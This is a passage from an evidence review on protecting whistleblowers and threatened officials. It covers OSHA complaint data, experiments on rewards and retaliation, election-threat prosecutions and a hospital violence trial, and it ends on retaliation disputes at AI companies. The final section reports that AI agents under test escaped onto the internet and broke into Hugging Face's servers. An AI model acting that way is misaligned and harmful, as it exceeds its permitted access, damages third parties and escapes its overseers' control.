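Low success rates go back at least to the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, which Moberly studied in *Unfulfilled Expectations*. Legal scholars had praised the law's protections as among the strongest in the world. Employees had filed 470 cases by July 2005, and 361 of them had reached a decision, according to The D&O Diary, a legal blog. OSHA decided 13 of the 361 (3.6%) for the employee, and employees won 6.5% of their appeals. Moberly's explanation, according to an article that The Employment Law Group reposted,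 is that OSHA and the judges tended to reject claims on a narrow reading of procedure, or because the employee or the disclosure fell just outside what the law covered.

By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, a success rate of 2.3%, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Counted the same way, without settlements and withdrawals, the rate was no higher from 2018 to 2023, at 9 out of 475, or 1.9%.

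### What complaint files miss

The largest gap in complaint files is that they omit people who never complained. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, yet OSHA docketed only 57 to 88 retaliation complaints a year from the whole aviation industry between 2018 and 2023. Complaint counts are also a poor guide to trends. Docketed complaints from nuclear power fell from 31 in fiscal 2018 to 13 in fiscal 2023, which could mean less retaliation, fewer workers or more fear of complaining. OSHA warns that a long backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards, because they would expect to wait too long for help.

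Some claims are weak, which lowers the success rate without showing that the law has failed. Michael Delikat, head of the employment practice at the law firm Orrick, told Treasury & Risk (2007) that some self-described whistleblowers were just disgruntled or had already lost their jobs, and that others complained about matters the law did not cover. But a dismissal does not prove that a claim was weak. The Labor Department's inspector general examined investigations from the year to October 2009 under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, and found that about 80% had failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

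The files therefore allow very different estimates of how many complaints were justified. For Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from 2018 to 2023, the share is 1% if only those that OSHA upheld were justified, 32% if those that were settled or went to court were justified too, and 61% if OSHA was also wrong about half of its dismissals.

Settlements distort the success rate further, because employers have most reason to settle the cases they would lose. Delikat said that many disputes end before the employee files anything, and called the cases that reach OSHA "just the tip of the iceberg". Suppose 100 employees claim retaliation and 40 of the claims are valid. Employers settle 25 of the valid claims before filing and another 10 afterwards. If OSHA decides the remaining 65 correctly, it upholds 5 of them, or 8%.

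The terms of a settlement are often confidential. OSHA records a settlement as a positive outcome whether the employee returns to the same job with back pay or takes a modest sum, leaves and promises not to discuss the matter. In the second case, the public may never learn about the danger. Even for complaints that OSHA upheld, the published tables do not show how many people went back to work. Privacy law restricts what OSHA can publish about individuals, so it releases mostly totals, and outsiders cannot use its data to trace what happened to each complainant's career.

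## Experiments and natural experiments on protecting people who report

Complaint files record what people did under the protection they had. To learn whether better protection would have brought more people forward, researchers have to compare similar people under different rules. Some have set the rules themselves and randomly assigned people to them, in a laboratory or a factory. Others have used natural experiments, in which a new law or court ruling changed the rules in some places but not in similar ones.

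### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Generous unemployment benefits reduce the harm of being fired. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) used large increases in these benefits to test whether employees report more when they have this protection. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose.

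In this kind of comparison, researchers measure how complaints changed after the increase at workplaces where benefits rose. They then subtract the change over the same period at similar workplaces where benefits did not rise, because complaints might have risen anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that complaints went from 20 to 26 per 1,000 workplaces where benefits rose and from 20 to 22 per 1,000 elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 6 − 2 = 4 additional complaints per 1,000 workplaces.

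The subtraction works only if complaints would have changed equally in both groups had benefits not increased. A state that raises benefits may also have a new government that hires more inspectors or tells workers about their right to complain. If benefits go up during a recession, employers short of money may also be neglecting safety, which leads to more complaints. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effect mainly in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. A general change in politics or the economy would probably have raised complaints at well-run firms as well, so this suggests that complaints rose because workers were less afraid of dismissal. The evidence isn't conclusive, since badly run firms may have had more hazards to report and may have suffered more in a recession.

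Higher benefits do not prevent dismissal, and could even lead to more of it if people who feel safer speak up and then lose their jobs. Counts of complaints at each workplace do not show what happened to the people who complained. Benefits would also help an AI researcher much less than a factory worker, because they replace only part of an ordinary wage and none of the shares an employee might forfeit. Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that they often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that the regulator will investigate.

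### Court rulings against retaliatory firing

American employers have traditionally been free to dismiss people for any reason. State courts gradually made an exception for employees who were following public policy or refusing to violate it. Courts extended it in 1973 to people who claimed compensation for a workplace injury, and in 1981 to whistleblowers. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) used this staggered timing to compare changes in injury rates between states with and without the exception.

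Adopting the exception reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%. The reduction began the year after adoption and lasted several years. The national fatal injury rate fell by 41% between 1980 and 1994, and Johnson and colleagues attribute about 14% of that decline to the exception. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In the 1980s, 27 more states, about half the country, adopted the exception. Half of a 12% reduction is 6%, which is about 15% of the 41% decline.

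Injury rates are a better measure of public benefit than the number of complaints. Employers also complied better with safety regulations after the exception, which suggests that they removed hazards once it became riskier to fire people for objecting to them. The effect was larger at unionised employers, where unions help workers to file claims. But the exception protected injured workers who claimed compensation as well as whistleblowers, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

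State statutes with the same purpose had less consistent effects. Those protecting injury claims made no measurable difference on average. Those protecting whistleblowers seemed to reduce injuries, but the result depended on the method of analysis. The statutes worked better in states with larger penalties for employers. Under the court-made exception, a dismissed employee could sue for punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay. By contrast, employers face no fines for violating the federal rule that protects people who complain to OSHA about safety. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

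Johnson and colleagues did not measure how many people employers fired for complaining. Employers may have stopped firing them, or may have made the workplace safer while finding other ways to get rid of them.

### Garbled answers in Bangladeshi garment factories

Legal protection is of little use to workers who cannot afford a lawyer or do not trust the courts. Garbled reporting protects them by making it impossible to prove from a recorded complaint that the person complained. Its first test in a real workplace was a 2021 phone survey of 2,245 workers at two denim clothing plants. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Researchers randomly assigned each worker to answer directly or with garbling. Interviewers explained the garbling to the second group and told them that at least one in five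 recorded answers would be a complaint.

Boudreau and colleagues then removed the effect of the added complaints to estimate how many workers had really said "yes". The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Harassment by line supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Range for the increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
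| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 0.4 to 8.7 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 0.7 to 8.1 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 1.0 to 8.6 points | 271% |

Garbling raised reports of all three kinds of harassment by about the same number of percentage points. The relative increases differ so much because few workers reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly. The ranges are also wide, so reports of physical harassment may have risen by less than half or multiplied sixfold.

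The effect appeared larger among men, who made up only 19% of the sample. Their reports of threats rose by 12 points, compared with 3 points among women, though this difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also tested two simpler methods. Some interviewers tried to build trust by talking about life outside work, and some did not ask for the supervisor's name or the production team. Neither had a clear effect across all three kinds of harassment. Boudreau and colleagues had reported in a 2022 draft that leaving out these details raised reports of physical harassment by 279%, but in the later analysis the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Leaving names off a form may therefore be a weaker protection than making the answer deniable. It also prevents the company from identifying which teams have a problem.

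According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the garbled answers showed the company that an estimated 72% of teams had at least one worker who had been threatened by their supervisor, and 40% had at least one who had experienced sexual harassment. Firing so many supervisors would have been very costly, and the researchers suggested that changing their behaviour might cost less.

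Nobody had an independent record of who had suffered harassment, so the experiment can't show that all the extra reports were true. Workers had little reason to lie, because they knew the results would inform general company policy. Telling them that at least one in five answers would be a complaint may have made complaining seem more normal, which would increase reports even among people who weren't afraid. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that the effect could change if a company used the method for years. Managers might threaten harsher punishments to make up for the noise, and workers might learn to accuse innocent managers.

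Workers still had to trust the interviewer, who heard the real answer. The interviewers came from a university institute, not from the company.

### Cash rewards and public judgement

A government can pay people to report instead of making reporting less risky. Critics worry that payment makes whistleblowers look greedy and puts off people who would have reported on principle. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested this in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020) with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

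Each imaginary firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team tasks to build some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by solving difficult sums or by breaking the law, which took $1 from each of six people playing the public. The employees received part of the fund, so they benefited from the offence. Each employee had to decide whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, employees who reported also received a $5 reward. In some, members of the public could send them a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the offence had cost them money.

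| Employees willing to report | Neither reward nor judgement | Reward only | Public judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by 31 percentage points or more in every comparison except the one where the public knew about the harm but could not comment. Butler and colleagues did not expect this exception and could only speculate about the reason. On average, the prospect of public judgement lowered reporting by about 15 points when the public was unaware of the harm and raised it by about 16 points when it was aware. Butler and colleagues found no sign that a reward made public approval less effective. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 26 employees, so one person's decision moves it by about 4 points.

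AI safety staff often warn about harm that has not happened yet, which is closer to the situation in which the public is unaware. If the laboratory result carries over, publicity would discourage some of them from reporting. The game had no dismissals, so it could not test whether reporters would keep their jobs. It also had too few managers to measure deterrence well. About 8% of the 103 managers broke the law, and rewards made no significant difference to that rate.

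Rewards also seem to increase reporting outside the laboratory. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies on behalf of the government for defrauding it, and receive up to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined what happened after appeals court decisions increased the financial incentive to sue. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and intervened in a larger share of cases. An older comparison by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, cited by Butler and colleagues, found that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in sectors where they could receive a reward under the Act, and 14% elsewhere. The court decisions give better evidence that rewards cause more reporting, because the sectors covered by the Act may differ from others in many ways.

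Payment can also discourage reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and randomly offered some of them money for reporting absences. Some employees also saw examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face. Fiorin concluded that reluctance to take money for harming others can reverse the effect of a reward. These employees were reporting on their peers, whereas participants in the laboratory game reported a manager who had harmed the public.

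Rewards for reporting suit AI oversight staff less well than people who come across fraud by accident. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends rewards, but suggests that people such as auditors may not need them because finding wrongdoing is already their job. The same could apply to safety testers. A warning that an AI model is dangerous also may not recover any money to fund a reward.

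### Whether protection attracts weak or self-serving claims

Employers have long argued that protecting people who report encourages false complaints from employees who expect to be fired for poor work, because they can then call the dismissal retaliation. If many employees do this, investigators waste time on false claims and begin to ignore true ones, and managers who break the rules have less to fear. In that case, a rise in reports would be a sign that the protection is failing.

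*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this argument with 600 participants, almost all students at the University of Hamburg. They played in groups of four. An employer decided whether to break a rule for profit at a third party's expense. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report a violation, truthfully or not. A prosecutor, who knew only whether there was a report, decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could replace the employee. Half the employees were unproductive, so the employer gained by replacing them whether they reported or not.

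In one version, employees had no protection. In another, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report, even a false one. Each of these two versions had 120 participants.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who filed a false report | 14% | 38% |
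| Unproductive employees who filed a false report | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Employers who broke the rule with a productive employee | 42% | 56% |
| Employers who broke the rule with an unproductive employee | 38% | 39% |

Protection produced more true reports but also many more false ones, and prosecutors investigated fewer reports as a result. A prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating a guilty employer, 20 for ignoring a guilty one, 20 for investigating an innocent one, and none for ignoring an innocent one. Prosecutors who cared only about their own points should therefore investigate only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection and 58% with it. Prosecutors still investigated most reports, partly because some of them cared about the third party. Those who gave more away in a separate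 sharing game were more likely to investigate.

The figures also imply that protection made rule-breaking slightly safer. Without protection, an employer who broke the rule with an unproductive employee had about a 75% chance of being investigated, including the few investigations that prosecutors opened without a report (0.76 × 0.93 + 0.24 × 0.19). With protection, the chance was about 64%. For employers with a productive employee, it fell from about 66% to 60%. This helps explain why protection did not deter employers, even though almost every violation led to a report. The rise in rule-breaking from 42% to 56% was not statistically significant.

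The experiment shows how false claims can undermine protection, but not how common they are in real workplaces. Half the employees were almost certain to lose their jobs unless they reported, and a false report brought no penalty or damage to their reputation. The result also depends on the resources an investigation takes. A regulator that can reject a weak claim with one phone call or document request can handle far more false reports than these prosecutors could.

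In a third version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the violation. Compared with the version in which any report earned protection, employees filed substantially fewer false reports and employers broke the rule less often. Employees were also more willing to report real violations than those with no protection. But the employees in this game knew exactly what the employer had done, and investigations revealed the truth. An AI safety tester might have good reason to believe that a model is dangerous but turn out to be wrong. A law that protected only confirmed reports would not protect that tester, and others might wait until they were certain before reporting a danger.

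The field studies do not show false claims overwhelming the system. When benefits rose, violations and penalties increased along with complaints, so at least some of the extra complaints probably concerned real hazards, though they could have been weaker on average. The False Claims Act results are more informative because the government intervened in a larger share of lawsuits when rewards were higher. If it treated the old lawsuits as before, it must have intervened in a larger share of the new ones. The new lawsuits were therefore probably at least as strong, unless the government had lowered its standards. The fall in injuries after the court rulings also counts against the idea that protection generally weakens deterrence. None of this rules out individual abuse, and all three studies concern areas where an inspector or a court can check the facts, which is harder when a report predicts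 what an AI model might do.

### Whether protected reporters kept their jobs

None of these studies shows whether people who reported with protection kept their jobs longer than people who reported without it. The Hamburg experiment comes closest. Without protection, employers dismissed about 30% of productive employees who filed a report and only 1% of those who did not, even though replacing a productive employee cost the employer money. With protection, the software prevented employers from dismissing anyone who had reported. Real laws usually let the employer dismiss the person first, and the employee has to seek a remedy afterwards. OSHA upholds very few such complaints.

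Other research describes the harm people face after reporting but doesn't test whether protection reduces it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that 17 to 20 of the whistleblowers (57–67%) faced retaliation, and that fear of retaliation discouraged people in over 40% of the cases. A 2023 study cited by VoxDev, a website on development economics, found that people who reported violence by a co-worker had large losses of employment and earnings for at least five years. The violence itself may have caused part of those losses.

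Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, tracked up to 1,168 people who filed lawsuits under the False Claims Act, using court records, background checks and a professional networking site. Researchers could use similar data to test whether legal protection helps whistleblowers keep their jobs, by comparing whistleblowers before and after a change in the law with those in places where the law stayed the same.

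Even that comparison could mislead, because protection changes who reports. Suppose that without protection only 10 employees, all in secure positions, report a danger, and 2 of them lose their jobs. A new law halves the risk for everyone, so only 1 of the 10 loses a job. But the law also encourages 20 employees in weaker positions to report, and 6 of them lose their jobs. The share of people who lose their jobs after reporting rises from 20% to 23%, and the number rises from 2 to 7, even though reporting has become safer for everyone. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to follow everyone who was in a position to report, including those who stayed silent.

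## What happened when threatened officials were given protection

Laws against retaliation can protect people from their employers, but not from strangers who threaten them. Since 2020, American governments have tried to protect election and public health officials by prosecuting people who threaten them, keeping their home addresses secret and making their offices safer. Some officials have also had help from lawyers or open support from their superiors. Most of the figures on these protections count prosecutions and grants or record whether staff felt safer, and very few show whether the protections kept anyone in their job.

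### Prosecuting people who threaten election officials

Prosecution can stop a dangerous person and may deter others. In June 2021 the US Justice Department launched an Election Threats Task Force under its Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption and election crimes. Election officials reported threats to the FBI. The task force reviewed the reports and worked with FBI field offices and local federal prosecutors on the serious ones. It also held or joined more than 100 meetings and training sessions, according to the Justice Department's *Election Threats*.

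The Justice Department's task force on election threats received more than 2,000 reports from 2021 to 2024, opened more than 100 investigations and prosecuted 21 cases (Raw Story, *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections*, 2026). By September 2024 it had won 15 convictions and lost one case (Romero and Charalambous, *DOJ task force, formed in 2021 to fight election threats*, 2024). A Justice Department list of 20 cases included 12 defendants who had been sentenced by late October 2024. Ten of them went to prison, for between 30 days and three and a half years. Five of the 20 cases concerned candidates, party staff or party offices, not election officials.

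The task force prosecuted about one case for every 100 reports. But most of the reports probably did not describe a crime. A senior Justice Department official said in 2022 that the First Amendment protected the "vast majority" of messages to election officials, however offensive. If only the 100 or so reports that led to investigations described possible crimes, the task force prosecuted about one in five. In Colorado, the secretary of state's office referred 1,140 threats from January 2023. Those referrals led to 13 investigations and one prosecution.

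Threats are hard to prosecute because the law also protects angry critics. Prosecutors have to prove that a reasonable person would see the message as a threat and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2023, that the sender was at least somewhat aware it could be seen that way. The law professor Eugene Volokh gave Romero and Charalambous the example of "We're going to take you out", which could mean murder or defeat at the next election. Cases were also slow, and some charges came two or three years after the threat. Amy Cohen, who heads the association of state election directors, said many officials had stopped reporting threats because reporting them seemed pointless.

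The task force now appears to have stopped work. In March 2025, 31 senators asked the attorney general to keep it going (Route Fifty, *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks*, 2025). By June 2026 the Justice Department had fired most of the Public Integrity Section's lawyers and deleted a 281-page guide to prosecuting election offences (Spotlight PA, 2026). In October Nikki Fisher, formerly Oregon's chief election security officer, said the task force "appears to be defunct in practice" and had prosecuted no new cases. When The Guardian asked about the task force's status, the department pointed instead to recent indictments of foreign nationals for election fraud and identity theft.

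None of these figures shows whether prosecution kept officials in their jobs. Turnover was at a record high in the four years to 2024, and the task force was active for most of that time, but turnover might have been even higher without it. Surveys don't show a rise in threats since the task force went quiet, though many of the answers could refer to earlier years. There have been so few prosecutions that a researcher could ask each official involved whether they stayed and whether the conviction made a difference.

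### State laws and turnover

According to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Issue One, thirty-five states make it a crime to intimidate election workers or interfere with their work, six make it a crime to publish their personal information online, and ten let them keep their addresses and other details confidential. In the Brennan Center's *Poll of Election Officials Finds Concerns About Safety, Political Interference*, 73% of officials who said governments had passed protective laws since 2020 thought the laws had made their staff feel safer. Staff who feel safer may be more likely to stay, but the poll did not test this.

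Issue One and Ferrer and colleagues both measured turnover, but neither compared states with and without laws protecting election officials. Issue One found that 55 chief election officials in the West left in the year after the 2020 election, and 53 in the year after the 2024 election. The similar totals do not show that new protections failed, because 14 of the 53 were New Mexico clerks who had reached a term limit, and nobody knows how many of the others would have left without the protections.

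A simple comparison between states could also mislead, because the states with the most threats have the most reason to pass a law. In 2022 the Justice Department reported that 58% of potentially criminal threats were in states that had lawsuits, recounts and audits after the 2020 election. Suppose that without a law, turnover would be 45% in states with many threats and 35% elsewhere. If only the first group passes a law, and it cuts turnover by 5 points, those states will still have the higher turnover, at 40%, and the law would seem to have driven people out.

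Researchers could avoid this by comparing changes over time. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a research review, describes a study by Casteel that did so. It compared assaults on hospital staff before and after a California security law, using New Jersey hospitals as the comparison group. Ferrer and colleagues' records go back far enough for someone to do the same for turnover among election officials.

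### Keeping home addresses secret

California's Safe at Home programme, which started nearly 30 years ago for victims of domestic violence, gives each participant a substitute postal address. State and local agencies must accept this address in most cases when they create public records, and the secretary of state's office forwards the mail. In September 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom opened the programme to public health officials. Protesters had gone to the homes of health officers in several counties, according to KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat*. Newsom's order said that threats against officials' homes could "chill the performance of their critical duties", as the Associated Press' *Health officials eligible for state confidentiality program* reported.

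The Safe at Home programme now covers public employees and contractors who fear for their safety, according to the California Secretary of State's *What is the Safe at Home program?* Staff of a private AI evaluator would fit none of its job categories unless they were working for a public body.

A substitute address works best if officials get it before anyone has a reason to look for them, but the rules can make people wait. CalMatters (2026) reports that applicants must show evidence of credible threats. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Privacy for immigration support services providers* (2026), staff at reproductive and gender-affirming clinics need someone at the clinic to certify that it or its people were targeted with threats or violence in the past year. By then an employee's address may already be online, and a substitute address does not remove it.

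California therefore also restricts what others may publish about these clinic workers. A worker can demand in writing that a person or business stop posting the worker's personal information or image, and can go to court if they refuse. The demand lasts four years. Anyone who posts a worker's home address intending someone else to use it for violence can go to jail for six months, or a year if the worker is hurt.

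The second of these rules restricts very little speech because it applies only to people who intend violence. The first could restrict much more, depending on what counts as personal information. A 2026 bill to protect people who provide services to immigrants, which passed the state Assembly by 57 votes to 19, defines personal information to include a person's name, physical description and employment history. If officials could use a definition that broad to have posts removed, they could suppress criticism of their work as well as posts containing their addresses. A rule limited to home addresses and private phone numbers would avoid most of this problem.

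Nobody seems to have compared how long officials with and without a confidential address stayed in their posts. In Ward and colleagues' survey, only 2% of health departments reported demonstrations at a home or other private place. Even a programme that kept every address secret would therefore prevent only a small part of the harassment, though that part may frighten families most.

### Safer offices and federal cuts

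More than 90% of local election officials told the Brennan Center in 2024 that they had taken steps since 2020 to make elections more secure, such as training, new contingency plans and better technology. Some of these steps protect staff directly. Tallahassee's election office installed bullet-resistant glass, Arizona election workers practised responding to a gunman in the building, and poll workers in Michigan and Georgia got a way to alert the police and election officials with a single text message. Durham County, North Carolina, installed panic buttons and a separate exhaust system for its mailroom, in case a letter contained a hazardous chemical.

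Of the officials whose offices received extra government money, 83% said it had helped their staff feel safer. The amounts were small. Congress had approved $205 million in new election security funding since 2020, an average of about $20,000 over four years for each of the country's roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions. Election security also includes protecting computers as well as people.

The federal government also helped local election offices with security until early 2025. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out more than 1,300 physical security assessments for them in 2023 and 2024, according to the *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026). The Trump administration froze this work and eventually fired or transferred all of the agency's election specialists, ProPublica reported. The Department of Homeland Security said CISA had strayed from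 its legal purpose, including by "electioneering".

The cuts also seem to have frightened the remaining staff, whose job was to protect other officials. Two department officials said that people at CISA now avoid election work because they fear losing their jobs, according to Government Executive's *Inside Trump's overhaul of federal election security agencies* (2026). A department spokesperson said federal and state officials were still working together every day.

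States and counties have replaced little of the lost support. Norden reports that in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to address the cuts, and only 6% said the state and local response had fully made up for them. The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections reported that one in five officials said they were "not at all prepared" for swatting, in which a hoax emergency call sends armed police to someone's address. But 80% planned to coordinate with the police in 2026, compared with 62% who had done so in 2024.

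The effect of the cuts on turnover is unknown. The share of officials reporting threats, harassment or abuse did not rise between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but that is a poor test of the cuts' effect because security assessments affect how well an office withstands an attack more than how many people threaten it.

Besides costing money, physical security can distance election officials from the public. Locked doors and visitor screening keep out residents who want to ask a question or watch officials work, and some voters may find police at a polling place intimidating. An election office depends on public trust, so too much distance could add to the suspicion that leads to threats.

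### A randomised trial in seven hospitals

The best evidence that an employer can reduce violence against its staff comes from hospitals. Arnetz, Hamblin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Patient-to-Worker Violence in Hospitals*, studied a seven-hospital system in the American Midwest. They picked 42 units with a high risk of violence by patients or visitors, grouped them by type and size, and randomly chose half for a new approach. One of the other units soon closed, leaving 21 units with the new approach and 20 without it, with 2,863 workers in all.

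The researchers visited each of the 21 units once, for at most 45 minutes. They showed the supervisor three years of data on violence in the unit, including who got hurt and where, next to the figures for the whole hospital system. They asked the supervisor to work with staff on a plan, using a checklist of possible measures. Each unit chose its own measures, such as panic alarms, more frequent security rounds or training in how to calm patients. The other units got no visit or data.

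The table gives yearly rates per 100 full-time workers. After the visits, each row covers the six months up to the date shown.

| Period | Violent incidents, visited units | Violent incidents, other units | Injuries, visited units | Injuries, other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before | 8.05 | 8.32 | 3.24 | 3.43 |
| 6 months after | 6.71 | 14.36 | 3.22 | 4.90 |
| 12 months after | 9.81 | 10.96 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
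| 18 months after | 11.60 | 7.97 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| 24 months after | 13.77 | 15.41 | 2.81 | 8.09 |

In the first six months, violence fell to 0.83 times its earlier rate in the visited units and rose to 1.72 times in the others. The ratio of the two is 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.80), so violence in the visited units was about half what it would have been if they had followed the same trend as the others. After six months, there was no clear difference in incidents. At 24 months, the same ratio for injuries was 0.37 (interval 0.17 to 0.83).

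The whole table shows a smaller and less certain effect than these two results do. Both results depend on a sharp rise in the units without visits, and the other six comparisons found no clear difference. Averaged over the two years, incidents in the visited units were about 11% lower than expected from the trend in the other units, and injuries were about a third lower. The injury result is based on only 10 injuries in the visited units and 21 in the others.

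Underreporting is another weakness, because before the trial staff had left about 88% of violent incidents out of the official system. Arnetz and colleagues argue that the visits would, if anything, have encouraged reporting, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. Eight of the ten unvisited units that answered a later survey had also taken steps against violence, which could reduce the measured benefit further.

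The trial measured violence and injuries, not attrition, so it cannot show whether safer units kept more staff. The researchers used personnel records to count hours worked, and a similar trial could use them to count departures. The results may also not carry over to officials who are threatened by email, since a panic alarm offers no protection against anonymous messages. But a short visit with local data costs little, and an oversight body could repeat it every six months to see whether that stops the effect from fading.

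Safety can conflict with access. Staff at one hospital unit tried to lock its doors outside normal hours, with the support of hospital security, but doctors and administrators refused.

Training on its own has weaker support. *Effectiveness of the interventions against workplace violence*, a meta-analysis of measures to protect health workers, cites a review of nine randomised and partly randomised studies. The review found extremely uncertain evidence on whether education and training reduced aggression in the short term, and it found no reduction in the long term. Researchers have tested whether training works, which they have not done for confidential addresses, but the evidence was too poor to rule out a benefit.

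### Lawyers for officials

An official who faces a lawsuit or a criminal investigation needs a lawyer long before any verdict, and can run up large legal bills even if the case fails. A government can reduce this pressure by promising in advance to pay them. A charity can find lawyers who work for free, as the Election Official Legal Defense Network has done for American election officials since 2021.

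The need for a guaranteed lawyer is greater now that some officials fear federal prosecution. In July 2026 the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division warned state election officials of "potential criminal penalties" if they failed to keep noncitizens from voting, according to ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, DOJ warns state officials of 'potential criminal penalties'* (2026). In *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, Johnson (2026) described officials as having to choose between following federal directives they did not trust and risking a criminal investigation. Such a warning could be ordinary law enforcement or an attempt to intimidate, and outsiders may not know which for years, but a guaranteed lawyer helps the official in either case.

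The public may pay to defend an official who broke the law. But this risk is smaller than the risk posed by the immunity that Dal Bó and colleagues analysed, because a court can still convict the official.

Officials can also use the courts against people who harm them. A jury awarded two Georgia election workers $148 million in damages from Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, for defaming them. An award like that may compensate people and deter others from spreading lies, but it comes too late to help someone decide whether to stay through the next election. Nobody seems to have tested whether guaranteed legal help makes officials stay longer or stand by their decisions more firmly.

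### Support from superiors

Superiors can ease the pressure on an official by defending them in public, or add to it by joining the critics. Two health officers who stayed through threats, Linda Vail in Michigan and Jeff Duchin in Seattle, said they had local support. In Arizona, Bob Bartelsmeyer left as elections director of La Paz County to take the same post in Cochise County, where the previous director had resigned after a conflict with the county's supervisors. According to Issue One, he left within six months, after election sceptics had "ridiculed" and "intimidated" him, and returned to election work in La Paz. It is unclear how much his departure from Cochise County was due to his superiors and how much to hostile residents.

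Public support can also attract more threats. George Stern, a former county clerk in Colorado, said that whenever his office responded to a threat, it received many more. An official might therefore prefer a superior who deals with the police and the press without repeating the threat in public.

*Improving the Psychosocial Work Environment to Prevent Sickness Absence and Turnover* (Corthésy-Blondin, Negrini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of 13 attempts to improve nurses' working conditions and found inconsistent results. Two of the attempts trained leaders. Turnover fell significantly after a programme for nurse managers in Pittsburgh, especially among new nurses. A course in ethical leadership did not significantly reduce intentions to leave, and in one study staff thought less of their supervisors afterwards.

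At four weeks, training nurses to deal with bullying had reduced their intention to leave, but the difference had disappeared by eight weeks. A survey taken soon after a new protection starts could therefore exaggerate its benefit.

Eight of the 14 studies only compared the same workplaces before and after the change, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway. Most of the programmes dealt with bullying by colleagues or with general working conditions. A manager can discipline a bully on the staff but not a stranger, so these results are weak evidence of whether a superior's support would keep a threatened official in the job.

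## Case reports of retaliation claims by AI company employees

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Several similar disputes at AI companies have become public since 2024, and in each the employer holds most of the evidence.

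### The Hugging Face incident and the leak inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

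The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records, and their report came out in late August. They called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Citing new reporting and research, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that the company might have limited the audit.

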